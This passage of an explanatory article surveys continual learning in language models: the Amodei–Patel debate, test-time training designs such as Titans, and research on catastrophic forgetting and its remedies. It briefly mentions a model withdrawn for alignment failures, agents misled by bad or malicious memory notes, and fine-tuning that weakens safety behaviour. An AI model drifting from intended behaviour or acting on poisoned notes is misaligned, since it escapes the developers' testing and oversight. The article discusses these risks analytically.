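Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had grown little since, and that models perform worse when people fill very long windows. Amodei answered that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and serves it with long ones. He said the remaining difficulty, storing and moving the intermediate results for all those tokens, is an engineering problem, not a research one.

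### Skills that nobody has written down

Amodei's main evidence came from programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and that people rarely complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code acts as an "external scaffold of memory". A new programmer can learn much of what the previous one knew by reading the code, but few other jobs leave such a complete record.

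Amodei thought this supported his view. If a model can read the code and know what a new employee would take six months to learn, he said, then the context was sufficient for that kind of learning. He is right, but only about knowledge that has been recorded. On productivity, Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the gains at Anthropic were unambiguous, and put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. Neither figure measures how much more a model would achieve if it could also learn on the job.

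They then considered a video editor who learns over several months what Patel and his audience like. Amodei expected an AI system to do this job by looking through old episodes, the history of edits and reactions on Twitter, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. He guessed that such systems were one to three years away. He thinks the record exists for video editing too, and that the model only has to find it.

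Some skills, however, can't be captured in written notes. An editor can write "cut the slow parts", but the skill lies mostly in noticing which parts are slow. The bank agents' task was easier to write down because a bank's policy fits naturally into rules like "when this happens, do that". Saved examples, like Patel's rewritten paragraphs, would convey more of an editor's skill than a description, but they take up room, and reading 300 before-and-after edits may not help a model as much as training on them.

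The founders of the start-up Engram, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, are betting against frozen weights. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes their plan to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model can draw on as much knowledge of the company as someone who has worked there for years. They imagine everyone having their own model that is always training, but so far this is only a business plan.

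### Why a developer might prefer a fixed model

Amodei raised the other claim, that weight updates are undesirable, in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, also in February 2026. Douthat asked how well AI agents would stay aligned with the values and goals their developer intended once millions of them were interacting. Amodei answered that today's agents have fixed weights. A lot can go wrong as they meet a million different situations, but it is always the same agent, so "the alignment is a constant thing". He said that learning on the job would bring new alignment problems and doubted that it was necessary. He suggested that perhaps the way to make AI systems safe is by "not having them do continual learning". He could imagine an international agreement to avoid continual learning, and though he had many doubts about it, he said it at least didn't seem doomed from the start.

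This is in tension with what he told Patel that same month about Anthropic's own work on the problem. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic's solution turns out to be longer contexts and better memory. Otherwise, he was suggesting that the world might do well to avoid a technology his company was developing. His mention of a treaty suggests that he doesn't expect developers to hold back individually if changing the weights proves valuable.

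Freezing a model's weights also gives its developer a clear point at which to decide against releasing it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, and released GPT-6.1 Sol a day later. OpenAI could withhold one and release the other because they were separate, finished models. If Astra had been learning from its users and had gone wrong gradually, the faulty version would already have been in use when somebody noticed. A developer could still decide before each release by testing every update, but Tablan and colleagues list repeated evaluation and safety checks among the reasons that weight updates are prohibitive for many organizations.

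Frozen weights also make customer support easier. When a customer reports that a model mishandled a contract, the developer can run the same version on the same text and have a fair chance of reproducing the fault. If the weights have changed every night since, the developer first has to find the right checkpoint. Developers are also used to thinking of models as separate products. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei described each model as if it were its own company. In his simplified example, a model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and earns $200 million the next year, while the developer spends $1 billion on its successor. He compared this to developing drugs. The comparison suggests why a frozen model is convenient to sell, but a company could change its accounts if learning models earned more.

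An agent's behaviour can still change when its weights are fixed, however. An agent with six months of notes may act quite differently from the one that testers saw, and a bad note can mislead it. To guard against this in the bank experiment, the agent could save notes only after a conversation had ended, so that it wouldn't record a confident mistake halfway through, and a filter rejected malicious notes. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large had solved at least once without notes, it solved 10 with notes from corrections, a loss that the researchers attributed to chance. A person can read the notes, though, and delete the bad ones.

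### The questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions that experiments and experience could answer:

- Efficacy: can an update made after release give a large model a lasting new skill, or do the methods work only on small research models?
- Forgetting: how much does a model lose with each update, and do the losses add up over hundreds of them?
- Training signal: does ordinary use show a model what it should have done? The bank agents gained much more from corrections than from learning only that they had failed, and most users don't write corrections.
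- Advantage over context: given the same experience, does a model do better after training on it than it does with good notes or the full record in its context?
- Cost: is any advantage worth the price of training and serving weights that differ between users or change from day to day?
- Assurance: can developers test a changing model often enough, and undo a bad update cleanly enough, for customers and regulators to rely on it?

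## Updating weights while reading a single input

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights on the input it is given. This lets researchers test whether changing weights after release is useful without waiting for months of deployment experience. Some researchers fine-tune an existing model on the worked examples that come with a task. Others build models in which certain weights change whenever the model reads text, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow in these models.

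### One update at a time

A gradient step needs a target, and nobody supplies one while a model reads a user's document. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, therefore take the target from the document itself. In their test-time training layer, each token arrives as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The layer multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a key k and by another to get a value v. The key is like the label on a folder, and the value is like the folder's contents. The layer also contains a small model with weights W, which should return v when it receives k. Its loss is the squared error:

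ℓ(W; x_t) = (Wk − v)²

After each token x_t, the layer takes one gradient step:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

This is the usual training update applied to a single token, with η again as the learning rate.

If W, k and v are single numbers, the gradient is 2(Wk − v)k. With W = 0, k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.25, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4, so W becomes 0 − 0.25 × (−4) = 1. If the same key and value arrive again, the gradient is 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 = −2, and W becomes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The small model now returns 1.5 for this key instead of 0, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 0.25. To use what it has stored, the layer multiplies the current token by a third matrix to get a query q, and passes Wq to the rest of the network.

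If W is a single number, it can hold only one association. When the next token has the same key but a value of 0, W drops to 0.75 and loses half of what it had stored. A matrix can hold more, because updates for different keys can change different entries. If keys are pairs of numbers and W is (1.5, 0), an update for the key (0, 1) changes only the second entry, so the value stored under (1, 0) doesn't change. Real keys overlap, so new tokens partly overwrite what W stored from earlier ones, but a larger W generally loses less.

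### Learning to make useful updates

Storing these values won't necessarily help the model predict the next token, so ordinary training, before release, has to make sure that it does. This training forms an outer loop around the inner loop of updates to W. It runs the whole model over a text with the inner updates switched on and measures how well the model predicted each next token. It then adjusts everything that the inner loop takes as given, including the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries, the starting weights W_0, and the learning rate. In the example above, η = 0.5 would have taken W from 0 straight to 2, and the outer loop can find such a setting. Sun and colleagues also let the layer use a larger learning rate on some tokens than on others. After release, only the inner loop runs, starting from the same W_0 for each new text.

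The outer loop takes a lot of computation. To adjust W_0, for example, the program has to calculate how a small change to it would affect all the later updates. Those updates contain gradients, so the program has to compute gradients of gradients.

A toy experiment by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, suggests that preparing a model for these updates is worth the extra computation. They removed attention from a small transformer, so that it could see only the latest token, and let it take a gradient step on each token as it read. The steps barely helped a model trained in the ordinary way. But when an outer loop had trained the model to predict well after updating, it did almost as well as a transformer with full attention on texts of 128 tokens. Updating a model as it reads may therefore achieve little unless it has been trained for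 this, which fits Javed's view that a model should learn how to learn from the start. Existing models can still benefit from test-time training, but they seem to need better material than a stream of raw text.

### Fine-tuning on a task's own examples

Worked examples are one such material. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues used them in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

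A few examples provide very little training data, so the researchers' program turns them into many exercises. If a puzzle has examples A, B and C, the program presents A and B as solved and trains the model to produce the answer to C. It does the same for A and B, each time presenting the other two examples as solved. The program creates more exercises by rotating the grids, flipping them and swapping their colours, up to a limit of 250 per puzzle. It trains a new LoRA adapter on these exercises and uses it for that puzzle alone. The model then solves several rotated, flipped and reordered versions of the puzzle. The program reverses any rotations and flips in the answers and submits the two most common answers as the model's two permitted attempts.

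This procedure raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the public validation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. The result wasn't due to the weight updates alone. Voting contributed, the team had chosen its settings on 80 of the same puzzles, and it had already fine-tuned the starting model on artificial ARC-style puzzles. Adding another team's model and program-writing system brought the score to about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%, but the combined system scored only 47.5% on the organizers' hidden puzzles.

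Akyürek and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model ten examples of each task, without specialist preparation or voting. The model answered 50.5% of the questions correctly with the examples only in its context, and 57.8% when it also trained on them. Accuracy rose by at least two percentage points on 12 tasks and fell by at least that much on two others. The largest gain was in matching brackets, while accuracy in evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

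This is close to the evidence that supporters of changing weights need, since the model had the same information in both conditions and did better when it could also train on it. But training did not replace the context, since accuracy reached only 51.5% when the researchers trained on each question and answer without the other examples alongside. The updates seem to have worked largely by making the model better at using examples in its context.

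Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 ARC puzzles on one Nvidia A100 processor, or roughly seven minutes per puzzle. That delay would be too long for a chat but negligible for a problem that would take a researcher a month.

For a while, updating weights at test time was the leading way to use language models on ARC. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a system that helped win a 2023 ARC competition and had the highest score on the private test set in the 2024 competition. According to the paper, voting over transformed puzzles multiplied the system's accuracy on private puzzles by 2.6, and test-time fine-tuning then tripled it. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), predicted that test-time training would become the primary technique for tasks unlike those in a language model's pretraining. On ARC, that prediction has not held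 up well. Akyürek and colleagues' comparison includes a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers and is not known to update its weights.

### Practising for one problem

Many hard problems come without worked examples, so newer methods let the model practise instead. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. One is a test-time curriculum, a set of related problems that a program selects to suit the target problem. The model practises on them with reinforcement learning before it attempts the target. AlphaProof did something similar in 2024. According to Tandon and colleagues, a language model wrote a series of easier problems for each competition problem, and the system trained on those. This helped AlphaProof reach silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

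Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to the target problem itself. This works best when the score distinguishes a bad attempt from a slightly less bad one, as running time does for code. If every attempt scores zero, the model has nothing to learn from. Since the aim is one very good answer, it doesn't matter much if the model becomes worse at everything else.

When no program can score the attempts, training can treat the model's most common answer as correct. If six out of ten attempts reach the same answer, training rewards those six. This can improve a model that is usually right, but if most attempts share a mistake, training makes that mistake more likely.

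These methods are relevant to the training signal problem because they don't need a user to write corrections. They mostly suit mathematics, code and other work where a program can check an answer or where correct answers tend to agree, neither of which is true of Patel's podcast editing.

### Building the updates into the model

The purpose-built models address a different problem, the amount of computation that long texts require. A standard transformer looks back at every earlier token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network such as Mamba compresses the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. This keeps the work per token constant, but the state can hold only a limited amount of information. Sun and colleagues used the weights W as the state and the gradient step to compress the text into it.

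The researchers tested two versions of W, a single matrix and a small two-layer neural network. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the matrix version predicted about as well as a transformer or Mamba. At 8,000 tokens, both versions predicted better than Mamba for the same amount of computation. On books, both versions and the transformer kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba stopped after 16,000.

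Repeated updating was important to this result. In a small model, calculating every gradient from the starting weights gave a perplexity of 14.05, while calculating gradients from freshly updated weights every 16 tokens reduced it to 12.35. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

Whether this counts as a model changing its weights is partly a matter of description. Sun and colleagues prove that a simple version of their layer gives the same output as linear attention, an existing type of layer that few people would describe as learning while in use. They call W "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". W is specific to one text and disappears afterwards, so in practice it is more like context than like the base weights.

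### Surprise, momentum and decay

*Titans*, a design from Google Research, gives the model more control over what it stores. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, keep the same squared error but replace the plain gradient step with two equations. In the notation used above, they are:

S_t = μ_t S_(t−1) − η_t ∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

W_t = (1 − α_t) W_(t−1) + S_t

The researchers call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory predicts the value badly. The term with μ is momentum, which carries part of the previous change into the next one. Without it, the gradient could shrink to almost nothing soon after a surprising event, and the memory would fail to store the sentences that follow, which may matter just as much. The α term is decay, which makes room by shrinking everything in the memory, from no change at α = 0 to complete erasure at α = 1. The model sets all three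 coefficients for each token.

With μ = 0.5 and α = 0.1 in the earlier example, the first step again gives W = 1. In the second step, the gradient contributes 0.5 and momentum contributes another 0.5, so S = 1. Decay reduces the old W from 1 to 0.9, so the new W is 1.9 instead of 1.5.

A Titans model also has ordinary attention, which covers a short stretch of text, and some fixed vectors that hold general knowledge about the task. In the version that handled long texts best, the model retrieves information from its memory before reading each new segment and places it in front of the segment as extra context.

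On a set of common language benchmarks, the best Titans models averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the strongest competing design. The difference was much larger on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to find a detail hidden in a long irrelevant text. With a number hidden in 16,000 tokens, one Titans version succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the earlier test-time training layers. On another long-text test, removing decay from the memory module reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum reduced it to 87.1%.

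*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results difficult to reproduce.

### Training on the text itself

Tandon and colleagues removed keys and values from the inner loop. Their model continues to train on next-token prediction as it reads, so the inner and outer loops have the same objective. It is a standard transformer, except that its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. It takes a gradient step on each 1,000 tokens after reading them, or about 128 steps in a 128,000-token text.

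The updates change only the feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. The researchers paired each of these layers with another that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In a 24-layer network, updating six layers was enough for the model to keep up with full attention as texts grew longer, but updating one or three was not. Updating twelve brought little further improvement.

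At 128,000 tokens, updates took the same transformer from the worst loss of all the designs compared to the best, slightly ahead of full attention. The margins are small, though. In a model with 760 million parameters reading texts of 8,000 tokens, the method reduced the loss from 2.827 to 2.805, or perplexity from about 16.9 to 16.5.

The model was already ahead of full attention in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so part of its lead can't come from anything it stored while reading. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it has this early lead because it only has to be good at the next 1,000 tokens before its weights change again, whereas a fixed model has to prepare for every position in a long text. The comparison with the same transformer without updates is better evidence that the updates carry information forward.

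But they don't carry exact details forward. In needle-in-a-haystack tests at 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found the needle 64% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of needle. The updating model found it 3% to 6% of the time, and the same transformer without updates 5% to 7%. Both of these models have an attention window of 8,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, so they probably found the needle only when it fell inside the window.

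If a company's handbook mentioned the payment-testing rule once, on page 40, a model that relied on such updates might learn the handbook's general style but forget the rule. The needles in these tests are deliberately irrelevant to the surrounding text, so a rule that helps predict later pages might be retained better. Still, it would be safer to put the rule in a one-line note in the context.

These low scores are hard to reconcile with the high ones for Titans. Tandon and colleagues didn't test Titans, but they tested another key-value method that they describe as similar in construction. It found a hidden number 43% of the time at 16,000 tokens and 5% of the time at 128,000. Momentum and decay might explain the difference, but a successful replication would be more convincing.

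| Design | Largest model and its training data | Compared with | Effect on computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training layers | 1.3 billion parameters; public collections of text and books | A transformer and Mamba | Matrix version trains 10% faster than a transformer at 2,000 tokens; neural-network version is slow because of memory traffic |
| Titans | 760 million parameters; 30 billion tokens of web text | A transformer, recurrent networks and mixtures of the two | Memory module trains slightly slower than the fastest recurrent networks |
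| End-to-end method | 3 billion parameters; 164 billion tokens, mostly web text | Full attention and five cheaper designs | Reads 128,000-token texts 2.7 times as fast as full attention; takes 3.4 times as long to train at 8,000 tokens |

The end-to-end method trains slowly, which is a serious drawback because developers do most of their pretraining on short texts. Tandon and colleagues think they could avoid much of the slowdown by starting from a pretrained transformer, but they left this for future work.

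### Temporary changes in small models

Most of these methods discard their updates after each input. The experiments therefore show that changing a model's weights after release can help with the current input, but not that a model can build up skills over hundreds of inputs. Resetting also hides most of the forgetting. For example, training on a puzzle could make a model worse at French, but the software deletes the adapter before anyone asks for a translation.

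Whether keeping the updates works depends on how the tasks are related. When Akyürek and colleagues trained one adapter for all the ARC puzzles instead of one for each, it solved 24% fewer of them. The puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so the updates probably conflicted. On BIG-Bench Hard, where written instructions tell the tasks apart, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. Tandon and colleagues cite a robotics experiment in which a system that kept its updates throughout a video stream improved much more than one that reset. Video is a favourable case because each moment resembles the last. It is harder to keep an adapter across a stream of varied tasks, or to move new knowledge into lasting weights as Hope and the sleep framework try to do.

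In principle, a provider could save the altered weights after a session and reload them the next day. It would then have to store and serve different weights for every user. The experiments with Titans and the end-to-end method also don't test whether the saved weights would help with an unrelated text.

The end-to-end model, with 3 billion parameters, is the largest of the three purpose-built designs. Transformer's estimate of Gemini 3 Pro's size was more than 300 times that. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, but anyone with enough hardware can train an adapter on a larger open model. Adopting a new architecture is a bigger commitment because a developer has to risk a pretraining run on it. Tandon and colleagues found that their method's advantage over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters, then roughly levelled off.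 They expect the advantage to hold in much larger models, but this is an extrapolation.

As of December 2026, no frontier developer is known to use test-time training in a general-purpose model that it offers to customers. Google has come closest. Its AlphaProof system used the technique, but it was a specialized research system for mathematics. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has said that future Gemini models could incorporate Titans, but he did not present this as a plan.

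## Why new training erases old skills, and what limits the loss

When a model keeps its weight changes instead of discarding them after each input, every change can make it worse at something it could already do. A model with only two weights is enough to show why.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2, which the weights (1, 1) fit exactly. Task B is a single example with input (1, 0) and target 3, but the model outputs 1. Since w₂ has no effect on this input, the smallest change that fits task B raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The new weights (3, 1) fit task B, but the output for task A has risen from 2 to 4.

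Suppose instead that task B is the input (1, −1) with a target of 2. The output is 0, again 2 too low. The smallest change that corrects it raises w₁ by 1 and lowers w₂ by 1, giving (2, 0). On task A's input these changes cancel out, so the output is still 2.

The interference comes from overlap between the inputs. To measure it, multiply the inputs entry by entry and add the results. Task A's input has an overlap of 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, −1). In general:

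change in A's output = correction to B's output × (x_A · x_B) / (x_B · x_B)

For the input (1, 0) this gives 2 × 1/1 = 2, and for (1, −1) it gives 2 × 0/2 = 0. Overlap can also help. If task A's output had been too low as well, learning task B would have improved it.

McCloskey and Cohen found this kind of interference in 1989 in a small network that was learning to add. They trained it on 17 sums involving one until it got them right, and then on 17 sums involving two. After one round of training on the second set, it no longer answered the first set correctly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first. Adding units, changing the learning rate and freezing some connections didn't solve the problem. Interference was catastrophic only when the network learned its material in sequence rather than all at once.

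The two-weight model can also learn both tasks together. The weights (3, −1) give 2 on task A and 3 on task B's input, (1, 0). Training on task B alone never produces these weights, because its example doesn't change w₂. If a third task had the input (0, 1) and a target of 5, no pair of weights would fit all three.

Researchers call the tension between keeping old abilities (stability) and being able to learn new ones (plasticity) the stability–plasticity trade-off. A learning rate of zero would preserve all the old abilities, because the model would learn nothing. But the example suggests that a model can sometimes have both stability and plasticity, if it has room for the old and new material and if something in its training represents the old material.

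### How much language models forget

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and tested them on five others. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned from correct answers written by a larger model, while in reinforcement learning it learned from its own attempts. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

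| Model and new task | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tests | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
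| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Supervised training on general knowledge made Llama lose more than three points on other tests for every point it gained. Two of those five tests measure safety behaviour, which fine-tuning easily weakens, so part of the loss may be in caution rather than knowledge. Qwen lost less than Llama on every task, which suggests that one model's losses are a poor guide to another's.

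Models can also lose skills when a developer trains them on several subjects in turn. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), medical training reduced a Qwen3 model's accuracy on school-level maths by 32.5 points, to 44.1%. When the researchers chose the training examples by their gradients, the model's final maths accuracy was 61.8%.

Forgetting can be harder to detect in larger models. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical material. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed this loss. Forgetting showed no consistent relationship with the number of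 parameters.

### Lost knowledge, lost access and changed habits

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the weights have lost the old knowledge. Thede and colleagues therefore separately test what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. A model that starts writing shorter answers may know as much as before, but a customer who relied on the longer answers is still worse off.

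Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model can also lose access to facts it still stores. They trained a small transformer on the biographies of two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came from the same pool of answers as the second group's. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, then partly returned as fine-tuning continued, even though the first group never reappeared in the data. Recall then declined again, slowly and permanently.

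The explanation resembles the two-weight example. The model represents each person as a vector, and all these vectors share a component. Training on the new people therefore pushes all the old people's vectors in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the facts about the old people but barely changes the differences between their vectors. Once the model has learned the new people individually, training reverses most of the shared push because the model's normalization layers keep the vectors at a standard length. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and these cause the lasting loss.

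Subtracting the common push eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update also restored old facts. But when the new people's details came from both pools of answers, forgetting was slow and steady, with no collapse and recovery.

Other damage is harder to repair afterwards. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting in its models to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. Output embeddings are the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. Editing the rare tokens' embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten. A one-line change to the training code prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

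The style of the training answers can also cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which every training example is correct but the answers share a distinctive style. Adjusting the weights to fit that style moves the boundary between right and wrong answers on older tasks. If this applies to large models, checking the training data for factual errors won't be enough to prevent forgetting.

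### Replaying old material

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old material into the new training. In the two-weight model, suppose training returns to task A after reaching (3, 1). The smallest correction moves the weights to (2, 0), and another update on the input (1, 0) moves them to (3, 0). Task A's error is now 1 instead of 2. Each further round halves the error again, and the weights approach (3, −1), which fits both tasks.

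For a language model, developers usually train on both kinds of material at once:

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

Here λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. A company that adapts somebody else's model rarely has the original training data, so Marek, Cho and colleagues (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) had the model generate its own. When they gave a small Llama model only the start-of-text marker, it produced text resembling pretraining data, including a medical article, a piece about Cinderella and Python code.

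They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalizing changes in its predictions on the text it had generated. The penalty used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log[p(y)/q(y)]

In this formula, p is the original model's probability for each output y, and q is the new model's. If the original model gave two outputs equal probability, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of about 0.02, and a shift to 90% and 10% gives 0.51. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Simply training on another model's pretraining text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because that text was new to the model.

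*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar benefit in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Combining a substitute for the old data with a weak KL penalty reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average without reducing what the models learned. Replay also lets developers use a high learning rate, which otherwise causes severe forgetting. The higher rate partly offsets the computation needed to process the extra text.

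But replay can't make room in a model that is full. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a similar model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. Because small models are cheap to run, developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, and these models may have the least room to learn more.

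### Protecting weights and adding new ones

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects old skills without replaying old data. After the model learns task A, the method estimates how important each weight is to that task. It then adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

L_total = L_B(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

In this formula, wᵢ* is a weight's value after training on task A, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions on task A are to that weight. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls hardest on the weights most important to task A.

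The method treats each weight separately, so in the two-weight model it misses the solution (3, −1), where the rise in w₁ and the fall in w₂ cancel out on task A. Both weights are equally important to task A, so both springs are equally stiff. If λ gives the penalty the same strength as task B's squared error, training on the input (1, 0) ends at (2, 1). Task A's output is then 3 instead of 2, and task B's is 2 instead of 3.

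For large models, *MSSR* (2026) points out that a developer would need reliable importance estimates for billions of weights. This difficulty helps explain why replay has become the more practical choice. Thede and colleagues also found that general penalties on change reduced forgetting only by reducing what the model learned.

Adapters have a reputation for causing less forgetting than ordinary updates, and the title of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) sums up the early evidence. While an adapter is loaded, it can interfere with old skills just as an ordinary update can, though a developer can undo the damage by unloading it. In the two-weight example, adding an adapter of (2, 0) to the fixed weights (1, 1) gives (3, 1), which makes task A's output 4, as the ordinary update did. LoRA reduces interference only if restricting training to low-rank changes happens to exclude the harmful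 ones.

More recent results suggest that LoRA often doesn't prevent forgetting. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* also found substantial forgetting with standard LoRA. Newer designs confine updates to a few slots in a sparse memory layer, or have the model absorb updates in separate "sleep" phases.

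### Training on the model's own answers

In the table of results from Chen, Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning adds new skills with little loss elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern when they trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science and tool use. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills.

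They explain the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training with a small network that sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose the network sees a 4 and already tends to answer 4 or 6. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers and changes the network little. Supervised examples might use 0 as the answer, which is also correct but requires a much larger change.

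The KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%, even when they emphasized the weights that mattered for the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed supervised examples that were as close as possible to what the network already did. Training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm.

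Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing features of reinforcement learning one at a time. A penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Training on the model's own recent answers did matter, but the answers didn't have to come from its latest version. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model generated at the start of each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting.

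Later results give less support to KL divergence as the explanation. Chen, Razin and colleagues report that the relationship doesn't always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one set of data but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six data points. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more old skill despite a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which uses a different measure of distance, describes two models that drifted almost equally far but retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

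Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, question whether training on a model's own answers is necessary to limit forgetting. They note that some earlier studies used fixed settings for supervised fine-tuning, or chose the learning rate that did best on the new task. In their own experiments, settings that did about equally well on the new task differed greatly in how much the model forgot. In one case, a model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on the old ones. The new task's test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is about one question.

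Joshi and colleagues also revisited the worst case in the table, Llama's training on general knowledge. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen, Razin and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, but with answers from the original model rather than a larger one. This reduced forgetting, but the model never learned as much. Joshi and colleagues also varied the batch size, which may account for part of the difference. They found that self-distillation, which trains a model on its own answers, was less sensitive to poor settings than supervised fine-tuning but could still cause a great deal of forgetting.

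How much a model forgets also depends on where its supervised examples come from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model forgot much more broadly than a Qwen model when both learned from another Qwen model's answers. So it seems supervised training doesn't have to erase old skills. Developers can avoid much of the damage with careful settings and suitable examples, but they have to test old skills to find those settings, and they may miss damage to skills they don't test.

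Reinforcement learning also can't teach a model something it never tries. A coding assistant that always tests payment code with mocks will never earn a reward for using the shared database, so someone first has to supply the rule to use that database, through an example or in the context.

### A large model trained further

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 14 billion parameters. The main exception is *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from the news and legal information company Thomson Reuters. The paper claimed in August that many organizations could reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models. The team trained all 397 billion parameters of Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and news work. At each stage they combined replay with restrictions on how the model could change, and they used CapTrack to monitor its other skills.

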